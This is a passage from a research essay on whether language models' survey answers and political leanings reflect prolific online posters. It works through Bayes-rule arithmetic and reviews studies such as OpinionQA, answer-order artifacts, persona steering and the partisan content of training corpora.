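(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.8 / 2.8 ≈ 29 percent

Counting posts gives the same answer. If prolific posters wrote 800,000 of a million equally long posts, and one in 1,000 of theirs reads like a survey answer, they wrote 800 such posts. If the rate is ten times higher in the other 200,000 posts, those include 2,000. Prolific posters then wrote 800 of the 2,800 posts that resemble the prompt, and their share of those posts matters more than their share of the corpus.

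In the forum, 60 percent of prolific posters and 40 percent of the others support the policy. The table shows how the model's answer would change with the prompt. It assumes that people who write in the style of the prompt are as likely to support the policy as the rest of their group.

| The prompt is | Prolific posters' weight | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times likelier from prolific posters | 98% | 59.5% |
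| equally likely from both groups | 80% | 56% |
| 10 times likelier from the others | 29% | 45.7% |
| 36 times likelier from the others | 10% | 42% |
| 100 times likelier from the others | 4% | 40.8% |

If a survey-style prompt is ten times as likely to appear in other people's text as in the prolific posters' text, the skew falls from 14 points to less than 4. At a factor of 36, the prolific posters' weight equals their share of the people, so the skew disappears, and at higher factors it turns negative. These factors are invented, and measuring real ones would require a corpus with author labels. But the same model could plausibly show a large skew when it continues a forum argument and almost none when it answers a multiple-choice question. Prompting with a hostile thread would likewise give more weight to people who write insults, which is one reason to measure toxicity both with and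 without a prompt.

Longer prompts further reduce the influence of text share. The odds after reading the prompt equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, so in the example, 4:1 times 1:10 gives 4:10. If each line of a prompt is twice as likely to come from the other posters, two lines cancel the prolific posters' fourfold lead, and five lines reduce their weight to 11 percent. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and Liang (2021) proved that a model trained on a mixture of sources can learn from examples in its prompt in this way, by inferring which source the examples share. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, such examples overcome the starting weights exponentially fast.

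An experiment on a larger model supports the odds rule. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, up to 128 sample answers in the voice of a character such as a narcissist, then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. With more examples, that probability rose slowly, then abruptly, then leveled off. A formula that added up starting odds and evidence predicted results the researchers had set aside, with a correlation of 0.98. In the formula, later examples add less than earlier ones, so real models change their answers more slowly than the two-line calculation suggests. The researchers estimated the starting odds from the model's behavior, so the experiment supports the form of the rule but doesn't show that those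 odds match anyone's share of a corpus.

### Evidence that models infer who is writing

All of this depends on models being able to tell writers apart. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that training might teach them to do so because a person's traits, values and style persist across documents, so inferring them makes the person's text easier to predict. In Andreas's encyclopedia experiment, a simple classifier identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article, although the training data contained no mention of types. When he set the model's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89 percent of the statements it produced fitted that type.

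Models can also do this with real people's writing. *Language Models Model Us* describes a test in which GPT-3.5 was given about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles. It identified the writer's gender correctly 86 percent of the time, ethnicity 82 percent and college education 79 percent. A baseline that used only the frequency of each answer scored 50, 60 and 56 percent. GPT-3.5's probabilities for age and sexual orientation were worse than the baseline's. The post also reports that a base version of GPT-4 named the prolific blogger Gwern from a 300-word comment, with 92 percent confidence.

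People's comments on nonpolitical subjects can reveal their politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell if Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats. Given only a user's comments from one subreddit, it scored 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user, it scored 0.80 using only comments from nonpolitical subreddits. They had chosen users whose comments were popular in r/Conservative or r/democrats, so ordinary users would probably be harder to classify. The 0.62 score matters too, because a survey question is usually shorter than a user's comments in a subreddit.

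These inferences rely on how a text sounds, which can mislead. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged an author's age on examples that ran against the stereotype of how people that age write. If prolific and occasional posters wrote in the same style, a model could not tell them apart, and a prompt would not change their shares.

A model may also be able to name a person's trait when asked without using it to predict what that person will do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Adding a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt barely improved predictions of that person's responses, even in experiments on development, where age is known to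 matter. Applying Bayes' rule assumes that the model makes full use of the evidence in a prompt, and in these experiments the models didn't. The next section returns to this problem in attempts to steer models toward demographic groups.

Andreas concludes that a language model can simulate many writers without being any one of them. He argues that when the writers in a corpus disagree, we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief on the matter. On this view, a base model's probability of 56 percent for "for" is an estimate of how likely the writer of the text is to say "for" next. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about facts: a high probability means that a statement agrees with the corpus, which may be wrong.

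Kang and colleagues tested the simulator view on conversations. They had base and tuned versions of seven models write the next message in a human's place, then used MAUVE to compare the results with what people had written. A MAUVE score of 1 means that two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. On Reddit conversations and two sets of chatbot conversations, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the tuned versions scored much lower. So base models reproduce the variety of human messages well. But a model could closely match the messages on Reddit and still represent Reddit's users badly if a few users wrote most of the messages. The researchers leave open which groups of people are over- or underrepresented in the mixture.

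### Imperfect learning, repetition and rare topics

Real models only approximate their training corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) treats the match between a model's predictions and its training data as a working hypothesis, because calculating the match directly for a whole corpus is infeasible. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the words people choose to complete a sentence with the probabilities models give those words. The two correlate, but the models have major deficiencies in how much probability they give to people's answers. If a model's probabilities are off by a few points, the error could hide a skew of that size or be mistaken for one.

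A group's influence may also grow unevenly with its share of the training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers) recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 percent of the training text, but about 80 percent of them when biographies made up 40 percent. At 20 percent, it recalled almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 200 times. The researchers explain that a model uses its limited capacity where doing so most reduces its prediction error.

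This effect could favor prolific posters, because a model may learn the subjects they return to but not those of an occasional poster. But larger models have lower thresholds, and an opinion for or against a policy takes much less capacity to store than the birthplaces and employers of a million invented people. The experiment is therefore a better guide to which personal details a model remembers than to which side of an argument it favors.

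Repeating text in training has diminishing returns. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a simple formula from earlier research, in which the k-th pass over n pieces of text is worth n × δᵏ⁻¹ new pieces, for some δ below 1. If δ were 0.8, four passes would be worth about 3n new pieces, and no number of passes would be worth more than 5n. The formula implies that every extra pass helps at least a little, but in the paper's own experiments the model's predictions got worse after too many passes.

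In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text as the amount of new text that would have improved the model equally. In their main experiments, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about four or five passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Repeating a few texts many times did more harm than spreading the same number of repeats over more texts.

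These values measure how well a model predicts unseen text, not how much it imitates repeated text. A post that appears ten times in the training data counts ten times in the loss. The model may memorize the post and reproduce it when given a similar prompt, but learn little that applies elsewhere. If a prolific poster makes the same argument in 5,000 differently worded posts, those posts fall somewhere between repeated text and new text. The varied wording would probably make the model more likely to repeat the argument when given new prompts.

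Authors who wrote a tiny share of the corpus can still dominate a rare topic. Suppose that one person wrote a hundred-thousandth of the corpus but 90 percent of its text about a proposed bridge in a small town. A prompt about the bridge is very unlikely to come from anyone who has never written about it, so Bayes' rule gives this person a weight of about 90 percent. If there is too little text about the bridge for the model to learn from, it will presumably rely on what people say about bridges in general. A single author's influence should therefore be greatest on topics with few writers but enough text to learn from. It should be very small on survey questions about abortion or immigration, because huge numbers of people write about them.

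### How tuning changes the default speaker

A base model infers the speaker from the prompt, but a tuned model has a default speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In terms of Bayes' rule, tuning would put nearly all the weight on one kind of speaker, almost regardless of the prompt. Tuning data is also narrower than the web. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes it as polished, structured text that raters prefer.

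Some influence from the pretraining text remains after a model is tuned into a chatbot. Marks and colleagues point out that Claude, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors, patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, appeared within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining. Tuning changed how they were expressed but did not erase them. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models further on stories about human characters, and the characters' traits carried over to the Assistant. A chatbot could therefore pick up some traits from prolific posters, particularly those who resemble the Assistant. But Marks and colleagues developed their account at Anthropic, which is unsure how completely the account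 explains chatbots and whether it will still hold as tuning becomes longer and more intensive.

Binz and colleagues found that tuned models predicted participants' responses in Psych-201 less well than the base models they came from. The difference was small but grew across generations of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. For models tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Psych-201 contains responses to psychology experiments, so these results don't show how far tuning moves a model's political opinions.

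Tuning can also exaggerate a small majority. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* notes that tuning concentrates probability on preferred responses and makes models overconfident. If tuning multiplied the log odds by ten, a base model's 56 percent support for the forum's policy would become 92 percent. Someone who saw only the 92 percent could not tell whether the corpus was split 56 to 44 or 92 to 8, or whether the raters had preferred that answer.

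## Do base models answer opinion surveys the way prolific posters would?

A direct test would need a survey whose respondents also reported how much they post. Researchers could average the answers twice, first counting each person equally and then weighting each person by the number of words they post, and see which average is closer to a base model's answers. Researchers have instead compared models with demographic groups, such as Catholics or people who earn less than $30,000 a year. These comparisons are evidence about prolific posters only if a demographic group is a good proxy for them.

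### How OpinionQA scores a model

Santurkar and colleagues set the method. They built OpinionQA, 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to personal finance, from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. They also used Pew's data to get the answers of 60 overlapping demographic groups of Americans. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters.

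Each prompt gave a question and listed the possible answers as A, B, C and so on. The researchers took the probability the model gave each letter as the next token, dropped the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100 percent. The result is the model's default answer distribution.

To compare it with a group's answers, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with N answers in order,

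match score = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

and a model's score for a group is the average over all questions. Suppose that the answers run from "a great deal" through "a fair amount" and "not too much" to "not at all", and that everyone in a group says "a great deal". A model that always picks "a fair amount" is one step off and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps off and scores 0. With only two answers, the score is 1 minus the gap between the two percentages, so a model at 60 percent scores 0.85 against a group at 75.

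The table gives scores for OpenAI's smallest and largest base models in the study, ada and davinci, and for text-davinci-003, a tuned model.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.716 |
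| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Protestant | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.694 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.701 |
| Atheist | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.713 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The base models best matched moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes. They matched people whose religion was "nothing in particular" about as well (0.824 for ada). OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberals, the highly educated and the well-off. All 60 groups resembled the general public more than any model did, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

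Tuned models scored lower partly because they put nearly all the probability on one answer. On a typical question, text-davinci-003 gave a single answer more than 99 percent of the probability, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 percent. People within real groups disagree, so a model with such concentrated answers has to score badly against nearly every group. When Santurkar and colleagues instead compared the model with each group's most common answer, it came close to liberals and moderates.

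Base models' scores differ little between groups, mostly by 0.02 to 0.04. Ada, with 350 million parameters, also matched nearly every group better than the other eight models did, including one from the same family that is 500 times its size. If the score measured how well a model had learned people's opinions, the smallest model should not have come first.

### Do the best-matched groups resemble forum writers?

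Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the base models imitate similar pools of internet writers. If so, the models should best match groups that roughly resemble those writers. The results for age and sex fit this, since American Reddit users in 2016 were mostly young and mostly men. All four base models in OpinionQA matched people under 30 better than people over 65, and men slightly better than women, although the gap between the sexes was never more than 0.01.

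Base models resemble prolific posters less closely on politics. The most active American Twitter users leaned heavily Democratic in Pew's 2020 data, but only two of the four base models matched Democrats slightly better than Republicans. The other two did the reverse, and all four matched very conservative people better than very liberal ones.

The education results are the hardest to explain. All four models matched people who had not finished high school best and postgraduates worst. But people who left school early probably did not write an outsized share of a corpus of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. A few of them may post a great deal, though the Reddit and Twitter figures give no evidence of this. Those figures also cover only the users of two websites, so they are a poor substitute for data on who wrote the corpus.

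### The preference for answer A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offered a simpler explanation for why base models seemed to resemble certain groups. The 2024 version of their paper covers 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. Their main test used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, and they then repeated it with the Pew questions from OpinionQA.

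A base model's answers hardly depended on the question. Americans split almost evenly between male and female when asked their sex, while nearly all of those asked whether they gave birth in the past year say no. A given base model spread its probability about equally widely across the possible answers to both questions.

All the models were biased toward whichever answer was labeled A, and the smaller ones often picked little else. The researchers suspected this was because "A" is a common first word in English sentences. To check, they relabeled answer B as "I", an even more common first word, and the small models switched to preferring I. The corpus was therefore influencing the answers through how English sentences begin. When the researchers used letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, the label mattered somewhat less and the answer's position in the list mattered more.

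They then removed these effects by asking each question with its answers in every possible order, or in up to 5,000 orders for long lists, and averaging the results. Base models of every size then gave nearly uniform answers to every census question, with each option getting about the same probability. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but this didn't bring them reliably closer to the American population's. Even GPT-4, the best of them, was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

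People are sensitive to the order of answers too, so a model might have learned this from them. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,578 pairs of survey questions. The second version in each pair had either a change known to sway people, such as a reversed list of answers or a leading phrase, or a change that people ignore, such as typos. None of the nine models reacted as people do. The closest was the base version of Llama 2 70B, but typos affected its answers in three of the five kinds of question. Tuned Llama 2 models reacted less than their base versions to the changes that sway people and more to the ones that don't.

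### How a model with no opinions can seem to take sides

Near-uniform answers can make the match score misleading. If a model gives each answer to a two-answer question 50 percent, it scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 against a group split 55 to 45, and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 against a group split 80 to 20. Ranking the groups by score would suggest that the model shares the first group's opinions, though it favors neither answer. The model would also score 0.70 against a group split 20 to 80, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two opposing groups.

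A model with a mild opinion can mislead in the same way. If it assigns the first answer a probability of 65 percent, it scores 0.90 against the evenly split group and 0.85 against the lopsided one. The lopsided group becomes the better match only when that probability exceeds 67.5 percent, the midpoint between the two groups.

The same arithmetic can make a model that answers at random look skewed toward prolific posters. In the forum of 100 posters, 42 percent of people support the policy, but 56 percent of the text does. A model that picks each answer half the time would score 0.92 against the people and 0.94 against the text, a difference of 0.02. For comparison, davinci's scores for the poorest and richest Americans in OpinionQA differ by 0.024. A model that had learned the split of opinion in the forum's text would score 0.86 against the people and 1.00 against the text, a difference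 of 0.14.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this artifact accounts for most of the base-model profile. In the Pew data, low-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics give the answers closest to uniform within income, ideology and religion, respectively. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, give the answers furthest from uniform within age and marital status. The match score rose roughly linearly with how evenly a group's answers were spread, and the answers of every model they tested on these questions were closer to a uniform distribution than to any group's answers.

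They left OpenAI's models out of the Pew part because of the cost, and AI21's models weren't among their 43, so they didn't rerun the original nine models. This matters less than it might, because the evenness of a group's answers doesn't depend on which model they are compared with.

Santurkar and colleagues checked the effect of answer order by shuffling the options, and were reassured that the ranking of groups barely changed. But shuffling can't remove this artifact from the ranking, because near-uniform answers remain near-uniform in any order and each group's answers stay as evenly spread as before. After shuffling, davinci's answers still matched those of people without a high school diploma better (0.810) than those of postgraduates (0.784).

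The leftward lean of the tuned models is more robust. Text-davinci-003 gives nearly all its probability to one answer, so it can't get a good score by dividing its probability between the answers. Its score on a two-answer question is roughly the share of the group that agrees with it. It matched liberals better than very conservative people by 0.060 before shuffling and 0.069 after. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that systematic biases could also have produced the apparent shift toward liberal groups. That may be true of some models, but a preference for the letter A would not explain a gap that remains after shuffling.

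### Newer models and the same objection

Many recent models still have trouble with lettered answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of a small tuned model by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Larger base models can fail too. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities of answer letters in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They found that the 14-billion-parameter base model did little better than a uniform distribution, although the 8-billion one did well.

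Some other base models are less sensitive to the order of the answers. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave base and tuned versions of several models questions from a large American election survey, with "Support" first in half the runs and "Oppose" first in the other half. They dropped one base model, Mistral Nemo, because it chose whichever word came first on every question. The other three base models (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B) gave the same usual answer in both orders more than 85 percent of the time.

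The researchers placed each model on a scale where negative numbers are Democratic and positive numbers are Republican. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged about −3. Two of the base models were within about a point of people who favor neither party, and the third, Llama, was at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. On the 2024 questions, all three base models were near the center. The tuned versions were 1.0 to 3.4 points further left than the base models in every case, which put them near the strong Democrats.

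However, a position near the center is hard to interpret. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as would a model that answered at random. Their consistency across the two orders is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing. A model that answered "Support" to every proposal would also be consistent, and it would look moderate if about half the proposals were conservative.

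Rewording the prompt also changes many answers. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, the stances of three base models agreed across prompts only 57 to 61 percent of the time. Tuning raised this figure for one model and lowered it for the other two. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) likewise found only weak political signals in base models.

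### Letting the models answer in their own words

In their main test, Grief-Albert and colleagues used 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey, each with four possible answers. They wrote each prompt as an interview, with the interviewer's question followed by a blank for the participant instead of lettered answers, and had the model fill in the blank 100 times. A second language model then sorted the replies into Pew's answer categories. It agreed with a human sorter 74 percent of the time and could use 79 to 87 percent of the base models' replies.

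The table shows their results for the general public, converted to the match score from OpinionQA. The prompts for these results named no group. A uniform distribution scores 0.818 on the same questions.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.867 | 0.784 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.871 | 0.858 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.870 | 0.784 |

All three base models beat the uniform distribution, so the strongest version of the objection, that base models offer only noise, does not hold for free text. The margin is modest and depends on the measure. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions identical, however many steps each answer moves. On that measure, the base models were off by 24 to 25 percent and the uniform distribution by 25 percent. The models put about as many answers in the wrong category as a uniform guess would,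 but their wrong answers were closer to the right ones.

Some of the remaining error may come from a difference in timing. Pew asked its questions in 2019, but the models learned from text that runs into 2024 or 2025. A model that correctly reflected a change in public opinion since 2019 would score worse.

Base models still seem to spread their answers too widely in some tests. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compares models with respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B spread its answers 1.22 times as widely as people did, while every tuned model spread them less widely than people. The base model still had the lowest Wasserstein distance of any model compared. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that tuned models tended to collapse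 to a single answer and did worse than their own base versions in every family that allowed a comparison.

When Grief-Albert and colleagues instead asked models to estimate what percentage of people would give each answer, the tuned versions were generally more accurate than the base versions, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate. Part of the reason is probably that the training text includes published polls, which report opinion per person. A model could therefore estimate correctly that 42 percent of a forum's members support a policy and still express support in 56 percent of the replies it writes.

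### Steering a model toward a group

If a base model has learned the opinions of many kinds of people, naming one kind in the prompt should make it express that group's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever version gave the best match.

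Most models moved closer to the group in the prompt, but by about the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. With steering, davinci scored 0.863 for Protestants and 0.807 for atheists, though that gap could be the evenness artifact again. The improvement from steering was modest and may be overestimated, because the best of three noisy attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if steering has no effect.

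Steering worked better in the free-text test. Grief-Albert and colleagues added one earlier exchange to the interview, in which the participant said, for example, that they were a Democrat. Very liberal people gave lopsided answers to these economic questions and very conservative people gave more even ones, so a uniform distribution matches very conservative people much better (0.834) than very liberal people (0.744). If the base models had still been answering almost at random, their scores would have shown a similar gap. Instead, Olmo 3 32B scored 0.846 for very conservative people and 0.837 for very liberal people, and the other two base models matched very liberal people slightly better.

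Groups that were far apart in Pew's data also tended to be far apart in the base models' answers, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.75. The differences between groups were only about 70 percent as large as the real ones in the base models' answers, but about twice as large in the tuned models' answers, which resembles stereotyping.

A longer description may help further. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, gave base models the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 life stories. They then had the model answer demographic questions as the narrator of each story, picked the stories that best matched real Pew survey respondents, and placed each one before the survey questions. The model's answers were up to 18 percent closer to Pew's results than with shorter demographic descriptions. This fits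 the odds rule, under which a longer prompt gives the model more evidence about the speaker. It fits less easily with Binz and colleagues' finding that personal details barely improved predictions of what an individual would do, although a method can get a group's overall distribution right without predicting any one member's answers.

Picking stories to match a real population resembles a correction for prolific-poster skew, because it replaces the proportions of the corpus with those of a population in which each person counts once. Moon and colleagues matched on demographics, so a surplus of heavy posters within each group would remain. Researchers could add a question about how often the narrator posts online, then compare the answers of frequent and occasional posters.

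### How large a difference a test would have to detect

On the survey questions that Wojcik and Hughes reported, the implied skew on Twitter was between 0 and 5 percentage points. On whether immigrants strengthen the country, the two-group formula gives 65.5 percent agreement when each person counts equally and 69 percent when each tweet counts equally. A model that matched the per-tweet figure exactly would score 1.00 against that figure and 0.965 against the per-person figure.

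Current measurements are much rougher than that. The best base models in the free-text test scored about 0.87 against the general public, an average error nearly four times as large as this gap. Averaging over hundreds of questions would reduce random errors, but not a tendency to spread answers too evenly, which could make a model look closer to either the people or the tweets. On the immigration question, it would push the model toward 50 percent and make it look more like the people than the tweets.

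A fair test would use free-text answers and include a uniform distribution as a baseline. It would compare the model with two versions of the same survey, one that counts each respondent equally and one that weights respondents by how much text they post. Pew has already linked survey answers to Twitter accounts, so the second version is feasible for at least one platform. The test would be limited to models whose developers release the base version, which excludes the leading chatbots.

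## Do a model's political positions follow the amount of text on each side?

Researchers can also compare a model with its training corpus instead of with people. Training pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, so if most of the text on an issue takes one side, the model should lean that way too. Testing this requires an open corpus and a way to judge which side each document takes. The test is feasible because researchers don't need to know who wrote the documents, but for the same reason it covers only one part of the argument, the claim that a model's behavior follows the volume of text.

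### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared eight tuned models with people and corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases. The people's opinions came from an earlier survey that asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. In one case, the Court ruled against state bans on religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 53.6 percent of respondents agreed, including 77.4 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats.

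The researchers asked each model about each case 30 times. The model's position was the share of its answers that supported the Court. To find a corpus's position, they first searched it for keywords. For a case about execution by lethal injection, the search returned 206 documents from Dolma, Ai2's open corpus. Llama 3 70B, which was also one of the eight models, then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it). The researchers converted the average rating to a probability and used that as the corpus's position.

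OLMo provides the cleanest comparison because it is the only model in the study whose exact corpus, Dolma, was available. Across the 32 cases, two tuned versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, and both were significantly closer to Dolma than to the surveyed groups. A correlation of 0.63 means that variation in Dolma's text across cases accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the model's support for the Court. With only 32 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.36 to 0.80.

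Results for the other models were mixed. Llama 3 70B's political positions correlated at 0.53 with those in RedPajama, a public corpus that approximates its training data, and at 0.48 with those of Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The positions of T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with those of the general public. Those of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with the main corpora.

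The other six models all correlated with Dolma. They include GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose developers haven't published their training data, so it isn't known whether those two learned from Dolma. Xu and colleagues suggest that the corpora have similar political leanings, so a model trained on one will resemble the others.

Using Llama to rate the documents may also explain the correlation. If Llama tends to overrate support for the rulings it favors, its ratings will partly reflect its own opinions. Other tuned models that share those opinions would then correlate with the ratings regardless of what was in the documents. The researchers compared Llama's ratings of 80 documents with human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.68, which is reasonable agreement but leaves room for this kind of error.

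Tuning could have changed the models' positions too. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models and their tuning data, and they argue that tuning shifts opinions relatively little. Yet Aldahoul and colleagues found every tuned model well to the left of its base version. Both findings can be true, because a correlation wouldn't change if tuning raised a model's support for the liberal side by the same number of points in every case. So a high correlation with the corpus doesn't show how far tuning has moved a model.

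### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* covers both base and tuned models. The researchers took large random samples from the training data of three model families, excluding code and mathematics. Two language models then labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The labels follow American usage, and the instructions gave "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "corporate welfare" as an example of left-leaning language.

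The last column of the table shows how well each model's positions on eight policy issues correlated with those in its training text.

| Training text | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
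| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example instructions and answers | Olmo 3, tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

More than 93 percent of the documents in every collection were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents always outnumbered right-leaning ones, making up 64 percent of the partisan documents in Dolma 3 and 86 percent in the example instructions and answers.

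The imbalance is probably real, and may be larger than measured. On news articles that people had labeled, the classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so it probably missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents in the corpora too.

The researchers also checked the result by counting documents from 94 popular American news outlets. In Dolma 3, 84.6 percent of these came from left-leaning outlets, or about 5.5 documents for every one from a right-leaning outlet. But the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 3.7, so the average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.5 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one. The imbalance in this check comes mostly from the number of outlets on each side, and less from how much each outlet contributed.

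Nobody has made the same calculation for individual authors. Dolma 3 might have more left-leaning documents because more of the people who write online lean left, because left-leaning authors write more per person, or because crawlers and filters keep more of their writing. Only the second explanation would be a skew from prolific posters, and a count of documents can't distinguish it from the other two.

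Documents also vary in length, and longer ones have more weight in training because they contain more tokens. If right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 were 1.77 times as long on average as left-leaning ones, the two sides would have equal weight.

The tuning data leans furthest left, which fits the leftward shift that Aldahoul and colleagues found in tuned models. Prolific posters are an unlikely source of this part of the lean, because much of the text doesn't resemble forum posts. One frequent topic in the example instructions has keywords including "request", "assistant", "harmful" and "stereotypes", which sounds more like a chatbot refusing a request than a person arguing online.

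### What the correlations measure

To find the models' positions, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting guides, such as a proposal to make childcare free for at least three days a week. They presented each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers each time. They then averaged the answers within each of the eight policy issues, on a scale from −1 (always against) to 1 (always for). A corpus's position on an issue is

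(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In the sample from The Pile, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed one, so the sample's position is (971 − 447) / (971 + 447) = 0.37.

The correlations with these positions are high but imprecise, because each is based on only eight points. The confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2 and from −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia, so Pythia's true correlation may be zero.

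The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to get. People on the left usually support four of the eight policies (a larger welfare state, environmental protection, liberal social policies and an open foreign policy) and oppose the other four (free markets, budget cuts, limits on immigration, and tougher law and order). A left-leaning model and a left-leaning corpus will therefore tend to score positive on the same four issues and negative on the rest, which is enough to produce a strong correlation.

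The correlations between the models' positions and the corpora mostly reflect the fact that both lean left. A hypothetical respondent who had never seen the corpora and took the left's side on every issue would score 1 on the first four issues and −1 on the others. Based on the paper's document counts, those positions would correlate at 0.90 with The Pile and 0.91 with RefinedWeb. Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, reached only 0.88.

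Xu and colleagues' study is less open to this objection because they also compared the models with Democrats. OLMo was significantly closer to Dolma than to Democrats, so a general lean to the left can't fully explain why it resembles the corpus.

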